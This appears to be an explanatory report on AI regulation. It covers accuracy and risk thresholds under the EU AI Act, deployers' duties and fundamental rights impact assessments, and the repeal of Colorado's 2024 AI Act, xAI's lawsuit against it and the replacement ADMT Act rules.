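Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no number. A number would be less informative than it sounds. Suppose a hiring tool and a panel of recruiters each pick 30 of 600 applicants and agree on 20. The tool rejects ten strong applicants and picks ten weaker ones, but its other 580 decisions match the panel's, so its accuracy is 96.7%. Rejecting everyone would be 95% accurate. For the strong applicants, the more important figure is the share of them the tool missed, which is one third.

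*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected it could score about as well across the whole population. In the Commission's instructions to the standards bodies, "accuracy" means the ability to perform the intended task, not the statistical measure of that name. A provider still has to measure that ability, and the paper identifies four choices the provider must make: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. Each choice involves a judgment about whose errors matter.

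The first two choices can change which version of the CV tool looks better. *Recall* is the share of strong applicants that the tool finds, and *precision* is the share of its shortlist that is strong. If the tool finds 20 of 30 strong applicants in a shortlist of 30, both are 67%. If the recruiter agrees to read 60 CVs, the tool might find 26 of the strong applicants, which raises recall to 87% but lowers precision to 43%. The F1 score, a common way to combine the two, falls from 67% to 58%. A provider that reported only F1 would conclude that the longer list was worse, even though the recruiter would read the CVs of six more strong applicants. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest reporting such metrics separately for this reason.

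The test set has to resemble the people on whom employers will use the tool, and groups defined by several traits, such as older women with foreign degrees, may be too small to measure. The choice of which answers to count as correct matters at least as much. Old hiring records cost much less than a panel of recruiters, but scoring the tool against them gives it credit for repeating past prejudices.

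Proposed ways to settle the threshold include a technical standard and benchmarks. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to choose, measure and document metrics, but to leave the acceptable level to providers and eventually to regulators. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage "the development of benchmarks" (*Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing any. Hiring would be hard to benchmark because the same CV can be strong for a nursing post and weak for a warehouse job.

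Comparison with people is more promising. If two experienced recruiters read the same 600 CVs and agree on only 18 of their top 30, a tool that agrees with each of them on 20 does about as well as another recruiter would. But providers would still have to choose whether to compare the tool with the average recruiter or the best one, and a tool can match recruiters by sharing their prejudices. The accuracy required also depends on the tool's role. In the skin cancer example, an app that replaces a dermatologist should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements a family doctor's check could be less accurate. The CV tool replaces a recruiter if nobody opens the other 570 CVs.

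Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are probably right that no single threshold could work across all high-risk uses. Even within hiring, a shortlist of 30 drawn from 200 strong applicants can't have a recall above 15%, however good the tool. They propose that providers document the reasons behind each choice so that others can challenge them. This helps only if the regulator has the staff and access to challenge them, and providers can still set low thresholds. For example, a provider that promises in advance to find 40% of strong applicants passes its own test if it finds 45%. A standard that fixed the metrics for each type of tool but left the threshold open would at least let employers compare products.

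### What risk to a right is acceptable?

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows how much room for interpretation each part of that definition leaves.

The estimated probability of harm depends on what the provider counts. If the career-break penalty wrongly keeps one application in 1,000 off the shortlist, the risk per application is small, but a tool that handles 200,000 applications a year will make this error about 200 times and is almost certain to make it at least once. The provider can truthfully report any of these figures. It can also collect very little data, observe no harm, and estimate the probability at zero. Gasiola and colleagues call such selective methods "risk hacking" and recommend requiring estimates under more than one interpretation.

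Severity has no natural unit. In its 2021 impact assessment for the Act, the Commission concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Courts do sometimes set a monetary value on these effects. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But there is no agreed value for an interview that an applicant should have had.

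The usual way around this is to rank harms as low, medium, high or very high, as several published methods for assessing effects on rights do. Ranking harms is easier to defend than pricing them, because courts already compare the seriousness of one interference with another. But Article 9 requires the maker to judge the system's overall remaining risk as well as the risk from each hazard, and ranks can't be added to get an overall figure. Five medium risks, for example, don't add up to a high one.

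Combining the two parts causes trouble even when the numbers exist. The standard formula multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible harm, P(E) its probability and s(E) its severity. A harm with a severity of 1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance scores 0.1, the same as a harm with a severity of 1 and a 1 in 10 chance, though few people would treat the two alike. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor sorts harms by severity before considering probability. As evidence, they point out that the Act bans certain uses because of the harm they do to people, however rarely it occurs. They would combine this approach with a weighing of the system's benefits and the costs of regulating it.

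That evidence concerns how the Act sorts systems into classes, so it carries less weight on how much risk may remain in a system already classed as high-risk. A severity-first approach also suits systems that could cause rare disasters better than it suits hiring tools, which are more likely to do moderate harm to many people. A provider could correct for this by rating the harm to all applicants as a group as well as to each one, but it would then have to decide how many medium harms count as a high one. The Commission has not published its own method. The Act requires it to issue guidelines on applying Article 9, among other articles, but sets no deadline for these general guidelines.

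Some cases don't require a common unit for weighing the gap against accuracy. In the sample entry, removing career breaks from the inputs cut the gap from 20 points to 4 and raised the number of strong applicants the tool found from 400 to 410, out of 600. Because the new version is better on both counts, the provider could hardly call the old one's risk acceptable. The lack of a common unit matters when narrowing the gap reduces accuracy and the provider has to decide how much accuracy to give up. That decision does not bind a court that hears a discrimination claim, and the head of product's signature in the risk file won't justify a penalty for career breaks.

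## What must an organisation using such a system do under the EU AI Act?

The employer in Lyon that buys the CV tool and a bank that buys a credit-scoring model both have duties of their own under Article 26, which covers deployers of every size and was left unchanged by the Omnibus. Article 27 also requires banks and public bodies, but not most private employers, to assess in writing how the system may affect people's rights. Both articles apply from 2 December 2027, except where the transitional rule exempts an old design.

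### Running the system

An employer starts with the provider's instructions for use. The current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires it to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to follow them. Putting the manual on the intranet is therefore unlikely to be enough. If the provider limits the CV tool to office jobs, for example, the employer could block it for warehouse vacancies. If the instructions require recruiters to read a random sample of CVs from below the top 30, the employer has to give them time to read those CVs.

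The employer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, a trainee who is not allowed to overrule the ranking lacks the authority, and a manager with 40 other vacancies to fill probably lacks the support.

The Omnibus relaxed a separate duty on *AI literacy*, meaning what staff know about the AI they work with. Providers and deployers once had to ensure a sufficient level of it. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, they must now only "take measures to support the development" of it, and need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be competent in that role, so the change is not a general relaxation of training.

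The employer must also ensure that its input data are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, as far as it controls them. It decides which applications to upload and in what form, though it doesn't control the provider's training data. Scans that the tool can't read properly would be poor input. A bank usually controls more, such as how many months of account history go into each score. The word "representative" makes more sense for the whole flow of applications than for a single applicant's file. If a provider built a credit model for salaried borrowers and the bank uses it mostly on freelancers, the input data don't suit the model's purpose.

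The employer must monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, pass what it learns to the provider. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the instructions list nothing to watch for, an employer could do very little monitoring and still argue that it had complied. The Omnibus lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions to look for bias, but it does not require them to look for it.

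Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. This exception covers only monitoring, so they probably still have to report problems and stop using a dangerous system.

### When something goes wrong

If a deployer has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. This duty could arise if, for example, an update made the CV tool ignore foreign degrees and the employer noticed that nobody with a foreign degree had reached a shortlist for weeks.

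The organisation must immediately report a *serious incident*, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authority. Besides deaths and injuries, the Act's definition includes breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page refers to "any risks or incidents", which is broader than the article itself.

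Suspending the tool in the middle of a recruitment round means reading applications by hand, which takes 30 hours for 600 CVs at three minutes each. An employer that examines its results closely may create this work for itself, so it has a reason to check little and report little. The duty to monitor is meant to prevent this, but it requires only as much checking as the tool's instructions specify.

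### Telling workers and applicants

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives. The duty clearly covers a tool that helps decide promotions, but it may not cover one that scores only outside applicants, since no existing worker is subject to it. National law may require more. Article 2(11), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows member states to protect workers more strongly than the Act does and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do so.

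A separate paragraph of Article 26 requires deployers of Annex III systems that make, or help make, decisions about people to inform those people that they are subject to the system. This covers outside applicants and the bank's loan applicants. Article 26 does not specify when the notice must arrive or how much detail it must contain, so one sentence on the application form might be enough. Article 86 also gives some people a right to an explanation of the decision.

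### Who must assess the effects on rights

A *fundamental rights impact assessment*, often shortened to FRIA, is a document in which the deployer describes how it will use a system, whom that use could harm, and what it will do if the harm occurs. Article 27 requires one from three groups:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
- deployers of the credit-scoring systems in Annex III, and of its risk assessment and pricing systems for life and health insurance

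Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess every Annex III system they use except those for critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, health care, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas in which private organisations may provide public services. The duty depends on the kind of organisation, so a private hospital that uses the CV tool to hire nurses appears to need an assessment, while a supermarket that uses it to hire cashiers does not. For lenders and insurers, the duty depends on the system, so a furniture shop that scores customers' creditworthiness before letting them pay in instalments probably needs an assessment too.

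Most private employers therefore fall outside Article 27, even though hiring tools are high-risk. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required impact assessments from larger private employers.

The employer in Lyon will usually still need a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA), which EU data protection law requires when using personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 26 requires deployers to use the provider's instructions when they prepare one. According to the law firm Freshfields, a DPIA concentrates on risks connected with personal data, while a FRIA covers a wider range of rights, such as freedom of expression and access to justice. A bank must often do both, but the Omnibus lets it copy the relevant parts of its DPIA into the FRIA or refer to them there.

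The deployer must finish the FRIA before it first uses the system. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one carried out by the provider. If the deployer judges that something has changed or is out of date, it must update the information.

The deployer must send the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, together with the completed official form. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the results, or the deployer to wait for an answer. A deployer that is a public authority must also enter a summary of the findings in the EU database when it registers its use of the system, but a private bank can share its assessment with the regulator alone.

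### A bank's assessment

Suppose a bank plans to use a new credit-scoring tool for personal loans from March 2028. Its assessment might contain the following entries, with invented figures, under the six headings that Article 27 requires.

| Required content | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| How the bank will use the system | The tool scores applications for loans of up to €20,000; the bank approves those above a cut-off, and loan officers decide the rest |
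| Period and frequency | Every working day from March 2028, about 50,000 applications a year |
| People affected | All applicants, especially young adults, recent immigrants and people whose former partner held the family's loans |
| Specific risks | A short credit history lowers the score. Of past borrowers who repaid in full, 24% of those with less than two years of history score below the cut-off, against 8% of the others |
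| Human oversight | Two loan officers review the 12,000 applications a year that score below the cut-off, and may approve any of them |
| If the harm occurs | A different officer re-examines a refusal within 14 days of a complaint; the head of lending can suspend the tool and reopen past refusals |

If 4,000 applicants a year have short histories and would repay, the tool would score about 960 of them below the cut-off. At the rate for other borrowers, the number would be 320. The true figure could well be higher, because the bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, and it may have lent to people with short histories only when the rest of their file was unusually good.

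The oversight entry also needs to show how much time officers have for each application. Two officers who each work 220 days a year would each have to review about 27 applications a day, which leaves roughly 16 minutes per application if they do nothing else. Whether that is enough depends on what they have to check, but the figures give a regulator something specific to question, which a statement such as "trained staff supervise the tool" would not.

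The bank must then judge how serious the risks are, but Article 27 prescribes no scale. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for EU-funded researchers, though it is expressly not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. If the bank rates discrimination as a high risk and a leak of applicants' data as a low one, it can't report the two together as a medium risk under this method.

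Article 27 demands much less of the bank here than the risk management duties demand of the provider, which must reduce risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The bank must describe the risks and plan what to do if they materialise. Article 27 does not require it to lower the 24% figure before launch, although discrimination law might.

### Templates and trials

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to run the Act, must supply the official form for the fundamental rights impact assessment. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft, with a notice explaining who must carry out an assessment and when. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes the draft as a set of questions that follows the structure of Article 27, written with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA).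 Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool.

The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to try it on one of their own systems and gave them until 4 December 2026 to volunteer, so this trial has no results yet.

Organisations that want to start earlier can use one of several unofficial forms. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments in 64 pages. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free desktop program from the Catalan data protection authority that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Deployers that use either one will still eventually have to submit the official form.

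A form will not help much if the people completing it don't know which rights to consider. FRA (2025) found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically, and that awareness of the different rights remains low. The agency interviewed developers, vendors and users in fields such as employment, education and public benefits, according to *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026). These interviews can't show how common the problem is, and they took place before the official draft existed, but they suggest that a bare list of the six headings would produce weak assessments.

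### Is it only a form?

The Spanish consumer organisation CECU thinks the law makes weak assessments more likely. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed template. The text of Article 27 supports this reading, since it doesn't require a bank to consult borrowers or have an outsider review its answers. A provider could also write one assessment and give it to every bank that buys its model, and a busy bank might use it with few changes.

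ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, wanted the Commission to consult rights bodies early about the questionnaire and to publish fuller guidelines alongside it. The Commission has partly done this by involving FRA and drafting the explanatory notice.

Supporters of fundamental rights impact assessments argue that deployers can gain much more from them than legal compliance. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for public authorities. It divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire. According to CADE Project's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*, the guide is meant to make assessments part of how an organisation governs its AI rather than a formality. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights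 (FRA) adds that assessing rights leads to technology that performs better.

FRA's argument is plausible for the bank, which loses business when its tool turns away people who would have repaid. It is weaker for a benefits office, which saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, at least until someone appeals. Good guidance helps deployers who want to find problems, but CECU's criticism is mainly about those who don't. For them, much depends on whether regulators read what they receive. Deployers would have a reason to do the work properly if a regulator sent vague answers back to them, or compared the bank's 24% with its actual refusals a year later. Article 27 does not require regulators to do either.

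## What did Colorado's 2024 law require, and why was it repealed?

Colorado's 2024 Act would have required an employer in Denver, unless it was small, to assess its CV tool every year for risks of discrimination. Both the employer and the tool's maker would also have had to take care that the tool did not discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on 17 May 2024 and signed its repeal on 14 May 2026, 47 days before the Act was due to take effect.

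### A duty to prevent discrimination

The central term in *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) was *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning any use of an AI system that unlawfully treats people worse, or has a worse effect on them, because of a protected characteristic. The protected characteristics included not only race, sex, age and disability but also limited English proficiency, reproductive health and veteran status.

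The Act relied on other statutes to determine what discrimination was unlawful, so it did not forbid every gap between groups. An employer could still justify a rule such as requiring delivery drivers to hold a driving licence. The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination also excluded a company's tests of its own system for bias. It likewise excluded using a system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", an exclusion that later caused a good deal of trouble.

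A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. The law covered decisions in the seven fields now in the ADMT Act, plus legal services. An output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could alter it, so a score that a recruiter read and then disregarded would probably have counted. A chatbot's summary of an interview would probably have counted too, because the definition included any AI-generated content about a person that served as a basis for the decision.

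Developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is a familiar standard in American law, and means roughly what a careful company would do in the same position. An employer that took such care could therefore comply even if its tool turned out to discriminate, but could break the law by being careless before the tool had harmed anyone.

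The maker of the CV tool also had to summarize its training data for employers, disclose the tool's known limitations, explain how it had tested for discrimination and tried to reduce it, and provide anything else employers needed for their own assessments. It could withhold trade secrets. If its own tests or a credible report from an employer revealed that the tool had caused unlawful discrimination, for example by marking down women, the maker had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every employer it knew to be using the tool.

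### What deployers had to do

An employer that used the tool had seven main duties. Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff were exempt from four of them if they met certain conditions.

| Deployer's duty | When | Small deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Use reasonable care | Always | Still bound |
| Run a risk management programme | Throughout the system's use, with regular reviews | Exempt |
| Complete an impact assessment | At first use, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Exempt |
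| Check that the system is not causing algorithmic discrimination | Every year | Exempt |
| Publish a statement on its website about its systems and their risks | Always, with periodic updates | Exempt |
| Notify people, explain adverse decisions, and offer correction and appeal | For each decision | Still bound |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering it | Still bound |

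The risk management programme had to set out the people and procedures the employer used to find and reduce risks of discrimination. The employer had to consider a recognised framework when designing it. The Act named two: the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A small warehouse company could have a simpler programme than a national bank.

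The impact assessment had to cover the tool's purpose, inputs and outputs, the risks of discrimination, the employer's steps to reduce them, any performance metrics, and the plan for monitoring. The employer had to keep the assessment for at least three years after it last used the tool, but had to share it only if the attorney general asked for it.

To qualify for the small-business exemption, a firm had to use the tool only as the developer intended, avoid training it on the firm's own data, and make any comparable assessment from the developer available to applicants. A 40-person architecture firm that let the vendor retrain the tool on its hiring records would have lost the exemption. One badly drafted condition, read literally, required the tool to keep learning from other data, so a tool that never changed after sale might not have qualified. Lawmakers probably meant only to exclude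 tools that learn from the firm's own records.

### Why audit evidence would have been valuable

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. Each violation carried a $20,000 penalty, according to *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which the AI company xAI filed in its later lawsuit against the Act. If a court treated each of the 570 applicants below the shortlist as a separate violation, the penalties could total $11.4 million.

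The Act's main protection against such a penalty was a *rebuttable presumption*. If a company had met its other duties under the Act and any rules the attorney general adopted, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general would then have to produce evidence that the company had not used such care.

Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply to each of two Denver employers, and each employer's CV tool shortlists 24 of the men (6%) and 6 of the women (3%). The first employer has no records, so it must persuade a court from scratch that it was careful. The second had an auditor test the tool before launch, got the vendor to remove a penalty for career breaks, and repeated the test a year later. Its audit reports would supply much of its impact assessment and annual review, which earn the presumption of reasonable care, and would help it answer the attorney general's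 evidence. The Act did not require an outside auditor, but a deployer could hire a third party to do its assessment, and an outside test would have been harder to dismiss than the employer's own checklist.

An audit could also hurt the company that paid for it. The duty of care covered "known" risks, so a report of a gap would have been good evidence against an employer that did not act on it. If the report established unlawful discrimination, the employer had 90 days to notify the attorney general. Some employers might therefore have preferred not to audit. The annual review was meant to prevent this. The Act also gave a defence to companies that discovered and fixed a violation through internal review, user feedback or adversarial testing, provided they otherwise followed recognised frameworks.

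Neither the presumption nor the defence applied when a rejected applicant sued under existing discrimination law. In such a lawsuit, either side could have used an audit as ordinary evidence.

### How the Act lost its supporters

Lawmakers introduced the bill less than a month before the 2024 session ended, and Governor Polis criticized it even as he signed it. xAI's complaint is a hostile source, but it quotes many of the public documents. In his signing statement, Polis wrote that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, while this Act regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". He was only partly right, because existing law already covered some unintentional discrimination, known as disparate impact. He also worried about the burden on technology companies and a patchwork of state rules. According to the National Law Review, he urged lawmakers to "significantly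 improve" the Act before it took effect.

In June 2024, less than a month after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. The legislature had still changed nothing a year later, when Polis, Weiser and several other Colorado politicians asked it to postpone the Act's start date from February 2026 to January 2027. In August 2025 Weiser called the Act "really problematic". At a special session that month, lawmakers considered a bill to replace most of the Act with lighter transparency rules, but they could agree only on a delay to 30 June 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* also attributes the stalemate to a lack of consensus.

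Polis convened a working group in October 2025. Its draft, published on 17 March 2026, dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and narrowed what developers had to disclose. The draft came out more than three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit can't have caused the change of direction. But it may well have hurried the legislature, since nobody had introduced a bill when xAI sued and Polis signed the replacement 35 days later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* cites both the lawsuit and long-standing industry pressure as reasons for the repeal, and notes that the new bill passed both houses by an overwhelming majority.

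### Pressure from Washington

On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It singled out the Colorado Act, which it said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one established a task force to bring lawsuits, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains. Weiser had doubts about the Act, but said he would challenge the order if the administration withheld federal money from Colorado because of it.

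On 24 April 2026 the US Justice Department joined xAI's case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI. The department argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It reasoned that a deployer that feared liability would adjust its tool until the gaps between groups disappeared, whether or not those gaps were unlawful, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

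The worry about nervous companies is reasonable, but they can narrow a gap without treating applicants differently by sex, as adding points for women would. They can instead remove a faulty criterion, which can also make the tool more accurate. In the earlier risk-file example, dropping career breaks from the inputs narrowed the gap and let the tool identify ten more strong applicants.

The federal campaign against state AI laws continued after the repeal. In July 2026, two months later, the administration cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in a new proposal against such laws (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In August it backed xAI in a second case, against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" software (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

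### What xAI argued

xAI makes the Grok chatbot, which recruiters, lenders and hospitals can use for many tasks. It filed six constitutional claims on 9 April 2026. The court then suspended all deadlines before Colorado had to answer, so no judge has ruled on any of the claims and the state has not filed its replies.

The first claim was that designing and training a chatbot is speech protected by the First Amendment. To reduce the risk of discrimination, xAI would have had to change Grok's training data, instructions or design, and therefore its answers to users. The obvious reply is that the Act applied to decisions about jobs, loans and homes, and an employer who rejects someone because of her race is not protected just because the rejection is in writing. This reply is stronger for a CV-scoring tool than for a general chatbot, whose maker might have to change its answers for everyone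 because a few customers use it for hiring.

xAI's second claim concerned compelled speech. The Act would have made it describe the risks of discrimination in its product to customers, the public and the attorney general. American courts give states more room to require plain factual disclosures, such as calorie counts on menus. xAI argued that this leeway covers only misleading advertising, and that assessing discrimination means taking sides in a political debate. This was probably its most serious claim. A summary of training data looks factual, but an estimate of foreseeable discrimination requires judgment. The Act did exempt companies from any obligation that adversely affected their freedom of speech, though this gave them little help in working out which documents they could leave unwritten.

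xAI based two further claims on the Constitution's protection of trade between states. Because the Act protected Colorado residents wherever they were, xAI might have been liable for a medical decision about a Coloradan visiting a clinic in another state. Lawmakers could have fixed this by limiting the Act to opportunities in Colorado. xAI also argued that the burden on national commerce far outweighed the local benefit, because existing statutes "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes". Elsewhere in the complaint, however, it described those statutes as aimed at intentional discrimination and objected that the Act went further.

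xAI's fifth claim was that the Act was too vague. It asked, for instance, how many customer complaints would amount to a "credible report" and how far back "historical discrimination" went. Courts routinely apply standards like reasonable care, so those words alone would probably not have led a court to strike down the Act. But the attorney general, who could have clarified them through rules, had not adopted any final rules two months before the start date.

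Finally, xAI argued that the exclusion for diversity was itself discrimination, because a developer could escape liability by building a system that favoured some groups. The exclusion seems narrower than that, since it covered systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, such as one that advertises a job to more women. A system that ranked women higher once they had applied would probably not have qualified.

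### Should Colorado have kept it?

The best argument for the Act is that it placed duties on the companies that could detect discrimination. Unlike a rejected applicant, an employer can tally the results of hundreds of decisions, and the developer knows what went into the tool and may hear from dozens of employers. Existing discrimination law usually depends on someone noticing the harm and suing, whereas the Act required developers and most deployers to look for problems before anyone sued. A critic could reply that nobody had to check the companies' work. The attorney general could request an assessment but did not receive it automatically, and a determined employer could have written reassuring assessments with little substance.

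Cost was the most common objection, and it was strongest for firms just above the exemption. A company with 60 staff that hires ten people a year would have had to run a risk programme and review its CV tool annually, even though it made too few decisions to tell a real gap between groups from chance. The Act would have let such a firm scale its programme to its size and rely on the developer's documents, which would have reduced the work, but the firm would still have had to understand those documents.

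Because the Act never took effect, nobody can measure what it would have cost or prevented. Judging by its text, its most useful parts were the annual check and the developer's duty to warn other customers. Lawmakers could perhaps have kept those for developers and large deployers while making the duty of care more specific. Instead, the repeal removed the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, according to Morrison Foerster, and the developer's 90-day reports, according to Lowenstein Sandler. In their place, the ADMT Act relies mainly on documentation, notices and explanations.

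### Does the lawsuit reach the new law?

A court order already limits enforcement of the ADMT Act. Magistrate Judge Chung's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on 27 April 2026 at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser, barred the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 Act "or any legislation replacing or amending" it from that year's legislative session. The ADMT Act, signed 17 days later, fits that description. The order bars investigations as well as lawsuits, and nothing in its text limits the protection to xAI.

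The bar covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, the attorney general could not pursue a Denver employer for a failure to notify applicants that occurred on or before 15 March, unless the court changed its order.

xAI has not made that request. Davis Wright Tremaine gave the deadline as 11 June 2026, 28 days after Polis signed the new law, but Chung's order counts the 28 days from "final adoption of rulemaking". The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, last updated on 16 November, shows no motion and no amended complaint. If the attorney general's adoption of the rules on 19 November counts as final, xAI has until 17 December, but the rules were reportedly not yet final on 3 December, so the deadline may fall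 later.

xAI will also need new arguments, since its complaint attacks a statute that no longer exists. Its equal-protection claim depends on the old definition of discrimination, and equal protection is the only ground on which the Justice Department joined the case. The claim about compelled disclosure could survive in some form, because developers must still document their products' risks for deployers.

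A federal court in Minnesota denied xAI an injunction in September, mainly because the company waited three months after the state passed its law to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Delay should matter less in Colorado, where the court's own order set the timetable.

The order suspends the attorney general's power to enforce, but it does not postpone the ADMT Act, so companies' duties still start on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) overstates the order's effect by describing Colorado's AI statute as "frozen".

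## What must companies do in Colorado from January 2027?

From 1 January 2027, the maker of the CV tool must give every Colorado employer that uses it enough documentation to use it properly and to answer applicants' questions. The employer in Denver must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and must write within thirty days to those it rejects. Neither company has a duty under the ADMT Act to take care that the tool does not discriminate. The law firm Davis Polk also lists "detailed consumer disclosures" among the parts of the 2024 Act that lawmakers left out, but the attorney general's draft rules would restore much of that detail.

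The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, as Staney reported. The Colorado General Assembly did not make the Act's start date conditional on finished rules, although Davis Polk describes it that way. The details below come from the August and October drafts, so a company should check them against the adopted text. Rule numbers follow the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The October draft moved the disclosure rules from Rule 6 to Rule 7 and the correction rules from Rule 7 to Rule 8.

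### What developers owe their customers

Section 6-1-1702 of the Act requires a developer to make five things available to each deployer:

- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data that went into training it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations, including known risks and the circumstances in which nobody should use it
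- instructions for using it, monitoring it and, where applicable, having a person review its results
- the information that the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices and disclosures

The maker of the CV tool might write that the tool ranks applicants for office jobs and that employers should not use it for warehouse jobs or dismissals. It might add that the tool was trained on CVs and hiring records from 40 employers and reads two-column CVs poorly.

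The August draft makes some of this more specific. The developer must describe its training data in enough detail to give deployers a meaningful understanding of it, and must disclose whether the data includes sensitive or biometric data. The instructions "should" explain how to find the main factors behind a particular score. They should also cover monitoring, which may include collecting and analysing aggregate data. A vendor could therefore tell employers to count how many men and women reach the shortlist, but the draft does not require vendors to give that instruction, and the Act does not require employers to follow it.

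The August draft of the rules does not require developers to disclose the tests they have run, including the methods and results. The attorney general had asked whether to require this while preparing the rules, and the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins thought that fuller disclosure could help employers compare tools. Under the draft, an employer that wants test results will have to ask for them before it buys.

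A developer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the deployer it is doing so. Under the draft, it must also give the legal authority for withholding them and find another way to provide what the deployer needs. For example, the vendor could probably keep secret exactly how much weight a career break carries, but it would probably have to disclose that breaks lower the score if employers need that fact to explain rejections.

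Developers must also notify deployers within a reasonable time of material updates and of changes to the tool's intended use, limitations or safeguards. An update is material if the developer knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to affect the tool's results in a way that matters for its intended use. Retraining the CV tool on three more years of hiring records would usually meet this test, though such retraining is hard to classify under the EU AI Act. Public release notes are enough if the developer also alerts each deployer to them directly.

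### Tools built on other companies' models

Many vendors build their products on another company's language model. Under the August draft, such a vendor is a *midstream developer* if the component it uses is itself covered ADMT. If customers configure the product further, the vendor must make reasonable efforts to obtain the component's documentation and must pass all of it on to those customers.

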